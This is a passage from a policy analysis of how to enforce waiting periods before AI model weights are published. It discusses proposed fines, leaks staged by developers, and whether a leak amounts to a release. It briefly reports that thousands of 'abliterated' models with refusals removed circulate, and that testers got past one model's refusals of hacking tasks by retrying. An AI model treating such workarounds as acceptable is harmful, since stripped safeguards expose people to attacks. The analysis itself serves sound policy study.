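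The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. It has the same 10^26 threshold as California's law and sets no waiting period. As in California, the transparency report is due by the day of release. But the bill treats publishing the weights of an already hosted model as a major change that can require a new report.

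The bill goes further than SB 53 on leaks. Any theft of a covered model's weights would be a reportable incident, even if nobody was harmed. A developer would have 72 hours to report it after having good reason to believe it had happened. The fine could reach $1 million per violation, and each further day would count as a new violation, so a developer that hid a theft for 30 days past the deadline could owe $30 million. These fines would apply to every developer above the computing threshold, including those too small for California to fine.

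The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as helping someone make a weapon that kills more than 50 people. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order 90. Together they could act as a waiting period of up to 135 days for a single model, after which the Secretary would need a new finding to renew the order. Sexton (2026) objects in *Check Before Launch* that the bill never requires anyone to decide before a release whether to block it, so the government would have to spot the danger in time.

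A developer that published a model in breach of an emergency order could be fined $10 million per violation per day, and a person who broke the order wilfully could face ten years in prison. An accidental upload could still bring the fine, since the bill requires wilfulness only for the criminal penalty. If a thief published the weights, the developer would have a good argument that it had not broken the order, unless the order also required security measures that the developer had neglected.

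The order would cover fine-tuned and quantised versions of the model, and would bind anyone who knowingly acted with the developer, probably including a website that posted the file at the developer's request. A partner who already had the weights and published them without the developer's involvement might not be bound.

Daily fines suit a hosted model because its operator can end the violation by switching the model off. With published weights, it isn't clear when the violation ends. A developer could delete its page within an hour while other people kept sharing the file. The bill doesn't specify whether the developer would then owe fines for one day or for every day afterwards.

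The FRONTIER Act has not passed. LegiScan's bill tracker entry, *FRONTIER Act*, lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but it is unclear what AI legislation they will pursue, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

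The sponsors are also rewriting the bill's effect on state law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the July text aimed to displace closely related state laws, and it names California's and New York's. *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, an issue of the AI newsletter Transformer, reported that several analysts worried about a gap, because the state laws would stop applying before the federal system was running. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a version that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She has not released the full text of that version, so the penalties may change too.

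Another House proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, has even larger fines. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, lists maximum fines of $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to cut off users and shut a model down completely. An open-weight developer loses that ability when it publishes, so for any company the bill covered, this duty could amount to a ban on releasing weights. This bill has not become law either.

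### How large the fine would have to be

Suppose a law required a 90-day wait, and each day of early publication was worth $100,000 to a developer, mainly from customers it would otherwise win later. Skipping the whole wait would bring in $9 million. If the authorities imposed a $1 million fine half the time, the fine would cost the developer $500,000 on average, so publishing early would leave it $8.5 million better off.

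The fine stops early publication from paying when its average cost equals the gain. If V is the value of each day, T the number of days skipped and q the chance that the developer has to pay, the break-even fine is

V × T / q.

Here the penalty would be $100,000 × 90 / 0.5, or $18 million. If the authorities succeeded only one time in ten, it would be $90 million.

The table applies the maximum fines from the laws and bills above to this invented case. None of those laws or bills punishes breaking a release date, so the table shows only whether fines of that size would be enough. It treats one euro as equal to one dollar.

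| Maximum fine | Average cost at a one-in-two chance | Result of publishing 90 days early |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California; New York, first violation) | $0.5 million | $8.5 million gain |
| $3 million (New York, later violations) | $1.5 million | $7.5 million gain |
| €15 million (EU, smaller companies) | €7.5 million | $1.5 million gain |
| $1 million a day for 90 days (FRONTIER Act) | $45 million | $36 million loss |
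| $10 million for one day (FRONTIER Act, emergency order) | $5 million | $4 million gain |
| $10 million a day for two days (same) | $10 million | $1 million loss |

The EU's fine would reach $18 million for a company with a turnover of €600 million and would keep rising with the company's size. That helps deter early publication, because a bigger company probably gains more from it. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that can be fined.

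A single fixed fine is also the same however early a developer publishes, so a developer willing to break the rule might as well publish on the first day. In the example, a $1 million fine deters a developer from publishing up to five days early, because five days are worth $500,000. A fine of $200,000 for each day skipped would remove the profit at any point in the wait. It would need to run until the permitted date, even if the developer deleted its page sooner.

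The calculation assumes that the developer cares only about money and that the fine is its only loss. A developer caught breaking the rule might also lose customers or government work. If it lost a $10 million contract whenever it was fined, an $8 million fine would be enough to deter it. But a start-up with $5 million in the bank can't pay $18 million. Raising the fine further would not deter it, though the threat of prison might deter its managers.

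How likely a developer is to pay also depends on where it is based. An American court might struggle to collect a fine from Z.ai or Moonshot AI in China. MacCarthy suggests allowing foreign developers into the American market only if they follow American safety rules. He argues that a ban could also cover the websites and cloud companies that distribute a forbidden model. This would give foreign developers something to lose, but it would not get the fine paid.

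### When the developer arranges the leak

A developer that wanted to avoid the fine could give the weights to a friendly outsider, let that person post them anonymously and then claim they were stolen. Some people suspected Mistral of doing this with miqu, though nobody has produced evidence. How well authorities could enforce a rule in such a case depends on what they have to prove.

Under strict liability, the developer pays a fine whenever its weights appear early, no matter who published them, so it gains nothing by faking a leak. The authorities only have to show that the file is genuine and that the release date has not arrived, so a fine is almost certain. In the example, just over $100,000 for each day of delay lost would be enough to deter early publication.

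Such a fine is harsh on honest developers. At the invented leak rate of 0.02 per holder per year, it would cost a developer with 5 holders an average of about $0.1 million over a 90-day wait. With 50 holders it would cost about $1 million, and with 500 about $5.7 million. Developers would respond by giving fewer people the weights, which makes an early leak less likely but may also reduce outside testing. A developer that discovered a private leak would have a reason to keep quiet and hope that the file never became public. A lower fine for developers that report leaks promptly would weaken that incentive.

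Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if it was careless, which is roughly how the EU's fines work when weights leak. This is fairer to a company that suffers a skilled theft. But a developer with excellent security can still stage a leak, and it holds most of the evidence. Courts sometimes infer carelessness from an accident alone, usually when the defendant had sole control of the cause. That inference fails when 50 partners also have copies. If the authorities could prove one staged leak in ten, they would need the $90 million fine to deter staging.

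The third option is a safe harbour, which would protect any developer that met a set security standard, such as RAND's level 3. Developers would know in advance what they had to do and have a good reason to pay for good security. They could also share weights with testers without risking a fine for someone else's leak. But a dishonest developer could pass its security audit and then stage a leak, so the protection would have to end if the developer took part in the leak or lied about it, and the authorities would again have to prove that. SB 53 already works somewhat like a safe harbour for leaks, except that each developer writes its own standard.

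Other rules could make a staged leak easier to prove. SB 53 bars a large developer from making materially false statements about its compliance with its framework, so publicly denying that a leak was staged could bring a further fine. It also forbids retaliation against employees who report violations to the attorney general, but only employees whose jobs involve managing serious safety incidents. An engineer told to upload the file might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law could still apply. If insiders' reports raised the chance of proof from one in ten to one in two, the break-even fine in the example would fall from $90 million to $18 million.

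A duty to report every theft would also help. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that claimed to have lost its weights would have to report the incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. If it invented the theft, it would be lying to a federal agency, a separate crime punishable by up to five years in prison. If it didn't report the incident, its public claim of theft would show that it had broken the reporting rule.

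A legislature could also combine these approaches by presuming that the developer is responsible for an early publication unless it opens its logs to investigators and shows how the weights got out. A developer that staged a leak would then have to forge convincing records and persuade its staff to back them up. The presumption would be hardest on an honest developer with poor records, because it might have no way to clear itself.

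## Do the leaks show that delays cannot be enforced?

Penalties cannot restore a delay that has already failed, so a delay rule is worth having only if it does some good even when some models leak. People who have considered the known leaks disagree about this. Some conclude that a developer should either publish its weights or never send them to anyone. Others want earlier and stricter control. A third group accepts that some delays will fail and looks for ways to use the days before they do.

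### Publish the weights or share them with nobody

The all-or-nothing view starts from the number of people who had LLaMA. In March 2023, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded in AI as Normal Technology's *The LLaMA is out of the bag* to a colleague who found the leak surprising. Thousands of people had the model, they wrote, so at least one of them was very likely to want to leak it. Many people in technology think it is unjust for companies to hoard models, and many resent missing out on them. If a leak is almost certain, choosing the recipients only determines who gets the model a few days before everyone else.

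Narayanan and Kapoor thought a low risk of malicious use would favour publishing weights, but they took no position on whether developers should do it. They also noted that keeping weights private makes it harder to study some basic questions, such as whether a model builds an internal picture of the world, because researchers need the weights to do so. Keeping weights private doesn't guarantee secrecy either. In July 2026, Google, Meta, Mistral and many other companies signed Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which warned that outsiders can breach closed models too.

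A leak is likely when a model goes to thousands of recipients, as LLaMA did, but much less likely when a delay limits access to five or fifty. After LLaMA leaked, Meta said it would keep giving its models to approved researchers, according to Nellis in *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims*. Solaiman took the Stable Diffusion leak as a reason to build safety measures into staged release and prevent leaks during it, and did not suggest abandoning staged release.

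A delay that fails partway through still gives people some time to prepare. If someone leaks a model on day 33 of a 90-day wait, a software maintainer who fixed a flaw on day 20 keeps the fix. A maintainer who planned the work for day 80 gets no benefit from the delay, and may be worse off than with no rule because they relied on the release date. Since a leak could happen on any day, a developer should finish its safeguards before the first copy leaves the company, and should help the owners of the most exposed software first.

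*Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Guzman, 2023) reported that some advocates of open research hoped the LLaMA leak would pressure companies to establish safeguards. Patches to other people's software would survive a leak better than safeguards that anyone with the weights can remove.

### The case for earlier and stricter control

The best-known demand for stricter control came from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg dated 6 June (U.S. Senate, 2023), they called the leak regrettable but predictable. They wrote that Meta had protected the model so lightly that the company "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They also said the company appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment before the release.

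The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and which safeguards it had used against a leak. They also asked whether it had considered offering an API, or a sandbox in which researchers could run the model under conditions Meta set. They gave Zuckerberg nine days to answer. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reports that he declined to comment, though Meta repeated its commitment to open science, and that experts complained the letter threatened open-source AI.

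Blumenthal and Hawley criticized Meta for sending out LLaMA's files when it could have let researchers use the model on its own servers. They did not ask for a ban, and they accepted that open access lets more people find and fix faults and that keeping AI expertise in a few companies could entrench those companies. Their complaint is a good argument for hosted access during a delay, but it isn't evidence that such a delay would fail, because Meta never tried one with LLaMA.

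Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued more broadly in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that publishing some models likely to appear in the near future could do more harm than good, because users can disable the safeguards and train in new abilities, and nobody can undo the release. They said developers should not publish such models, "at least initially", but might do so later, once society has become more resilient and better safety methods exist. They also said governments should enforce this if necessary, through licensing, liability or fines.

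This argument concerns the harm that publication does, whoever publishes, so it would stand even if nobody had ever leaked a model. But leaks make long delays especially hard to keep, and a wait that ends only when society is ready could last for years. The policy that Seger and colleagues recommend for the most dangerous models is therefore the hardest kind of delay to enforce. They still list staged release among the less risky alternatives to immediate publication.

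### Is a leak the same as a release?

The senators and the all-or-nothing camp both treat a leak as roughly equal to publication. For a determined attacker that is nearly right, because people routinely strip the safeguards from officially released models. In *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, CBS News counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", the usual word for a model whose refusals someone has removed. Attackers may not need such a version. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

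For everyone else, a leak is usually less useful than a release. The copy may be inferior, as miqu was, and it comes without documentation, corrected versions or permission to use it. A company that built a product on leaked weights would risk a trade-secret claim, at least at first, and would have no supplier to call when the model failed. The university groups that built on LLaMA took care to respect Meta's licence. Nobody has counted the companies that avoided leaked models for these reasons, so their reluctance is only a reasonable guess.

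People soon had LLaMA running on laptops, so hardware did little to limit its use. The largest open-weight models of 2026 are much harder to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Commey notes that the company recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI.

When a developer officially publishes a model of that size, cloud companies offer it to anyone for a fee, so users need no chips of their own. A reputable cloud company would probably refuse to host a leaked copy. The leak would then mainly help organisations with their own servers, including governments and well-funded criminals, while a small hospital's security team would get nothing. As models grow, a leak differs more from a release, and the difference favours the people a delay is most meant to hold back.

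The record of what people did with LLaMA is less alarming. Within days of the leak, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that people should rethink the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use a few months later. They doubted that cheap text would change much, because spammers and propagandists can already produce text cheaply.

Three months later, the senators had every reason to list the worst cases they could find. The actual uses they cited were people generating Tinder profiles and automating their conversations there, and Stanford's withdrawn chatbot. They also reported that LLaMA would write a note in which a fraudster poses as someone's son and asks for money, which ChatGPT refused to do, but they cited no case of anyone using LLaMA for fraud.

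This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, though not strongly. A reader asked them whether malicious users might be harder to spot, and they thought this possible but implausible. The support is weak mainly because LLaMA could do little that a criminal needed. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks that needed one click from the victim. It did this for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. If a model with that ability leaked, it could do real damage in the weeks before people update their software, and the lack of visible misuse in spring 2023 is poor evidence about that risk.

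### When only the law-abiding still wait

If a rule imposes a 90-day wait and someone posts the weights on day 10, criminals can download them that evening. A bank's security team that obeys the rule has to wait another 80 days, unless the developer had already chosen it as a partner.

After LLaMA leaked as a torrent, anyone willing to ignore the licence had the model, while businesses that respected it had to wait four and a half months for Llama 2. This did little harm then because few people needed LLaMA for protection, but the harm could be greater now. When Hugging Face investigated the attack on its systems in July 2026, it first tried leading commercial models, which refused to process the attackers' commands. Commey describes how the company recorded more than 17,000 attacker events and finished the investigation with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. If GLM-5.2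 had been leaked but still under a waiting period, a company in that position would have had to choose between breaking the rule and working without the model.

A rule could avoid this by ending the delay for everyone once someone confirms a leak. People disagree about how much defenders would gain. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, who argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. It also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also disputes the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. If Papadatos is right, ending the delay would give hospitals a tool they couldn't use in time.

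Part of Commey's model helps with this question. It covers the case in which a capable adversary already has an equivalent model, so that withholding no longer slows that adversary down. Write B for the yearly benefit of publishing to defenders and other users, M for the yearly cost of the extra casual misuse, I for the one-time cost of a release that nobody can recall, and ρ for the yearly discount rate. Publishing is then better than withholding when

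B − M > ρ × I.

The same condition applies to a delay that will end anyway, because waiting postpones both the benefits and the cost. With Commey's illustrative baseline values, ρ = 0.35 and I = 0.38, the net benefit has to exceed 0.133 a year in the model's arbitrary units to justify ending the wait. After a complete leak, most of I has already happened because nobody can recall the copies, and some of M has happened too. The threshold falls towards zero, so even a modest gain for defenders is enough.

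The case for officially publishing a model after a leak is weaker when the leak is partial. If only a quantised copy is circulating, as with miqu, publishing the original would give attackers a better model than the one they have. If one researcher has sent the file privately to another, few attackers may have it. And if the model needs dozens of accelerators, official publication would lead cloud companies to host it, giving access to many casual users who could not run the leaked copy.

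Ending the delay automatically after a leak would also reward leaking. An enthusiast could get the model released by posting it, and a developer tired of waiting could arrange a leak. The developer's fine for early publication should therefore keep accruing until the original release date, even though everyone may now use the model. The leaker's penalty should not depend on whether the delay has ended either.

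A quick review would be safer than an automatic rule. Commey suggests that a developer's release plan should state in advance what would reopen the decision. The suggested triggers are new foreign weights, a sharp fall in running costs, the removal of safeguards and a failure to deploy promised protections. A confirmed leak belongs on that list. If the review took seven days, the bank in the example would wait until day 17 instead of day 90. Meanwhile, the authority could let vetted defenders use the model on their own machines, as Commey proposes for emergency responders whose hosted models reject live attack code.

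### Rival models and copied answers

A delay can become pointless even when every holder keeps the weights secret, because another developer may publish an equally good model. How soon that is likely to happen depends on how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Researchers measure this lag by pairing an open model with a closed model it matches in performance and counting the months between their release dates.

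In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January on its general index of ability, up from its estimate of about three months the previous October. AISI's July estimate of four to seven months for hacking ability rests on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months earlier. In simulated company networks, including one that takes 32 steps to break through and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. On 16 October, Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on its hacking index.

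Suppose a developer finishes an open-weight model that equals the best closed model at the time, and developers not covered by the rule publish an equal model after the usual lag. The table shows how much of the lead would remain when a 30-day or 90-day delay ended.

| Estimate of the lag | Lag | Lead left after 30 days | Lead left after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, May 2026 | 4 months | 3 months | 1 month |
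| AISI, short hacking tasks, July 2026 | 4 to 5 months | 3 to 4 months | 1 to 2 months |
| AISI, simulated networks, July 2026 | just under 7 months | about 6 months | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking ability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | 5 to 6 months | 3 to 4 months |

On all four estimates, outsiders would take more than 90 days but less than a year to catch up. A 90-day delay would therefore hold back something attackers couldn't yet download elsewhere, but a one-year delay would continue after they could. The lag could also be longer than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though its writers call their data imperfect. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable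 than the strongest closed U.S. models" in hacking. AISI's testers warn that their result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Most open-weight models are behind the closed frontier, though. A model that only ties with other open ones has a much shorter lead, or none. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, Z.ai published GLM-5.3's 32 days later, and Mistral published Large 4's 62 days after that. These models are not equal in every ability, but a developer that had to wait 90 days could expect a strong rival to appear during the wait.

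The rival may well come from a country where the rule doesn't apply. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. He argues that an American ban would cede the world market to China and make safety risks worse. A 90-day wait would do less harm than a ban, but an American developer held to it could lose customers to a Chinese model that gave attackers the same abilities. If few people hold the weights, competition probably threatens the delay more than leaks do for a model with such a rival.

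Delaying such a model can still help defenders. AISI's testers describe the lag as preparation time, because defenders can use the best closed models for months before attackers can download anything similar. If the lag is four months, a 90-day delay extends it to about seven, as long as no rival publishes first. If the model leaked on the first day of the delay, defenders would lose the extra three months but keep the original four. They would lose much more if the leaked model were more capable than any they could already use.

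Rivals can also train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. The companies that signed Microsoft's letter call it common and legitimate, and want policymakers to deal separately with unlawful extraction from closed models. Hedlin wants the leading closed developers to sell distillation rights to American open-weight companies to shorten the lag.

Outsiders can't train a copy on a model's answers until the developer lets them use the model. Hosted access, the best protection against leaks by testers, therefore also makes copying possible. This hardly matters for a preview of a few weeks, because a copier has to collect a great many answers, train a model on them and test it, and the original weights may be public by then anyway. The copy is also a different model with only some of the original's abilities, whereas a leak delivers all of them at once.

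Distillation matters more when a developer hosts a model for six months or a year before publishing it, because a competitor would have time to train a copy on its answers and publish that first, without obtaining the original weights. The developer can close accounts that seem to be harvesting answers, but it can't tell how much a competitor has already collected through many small accounts.
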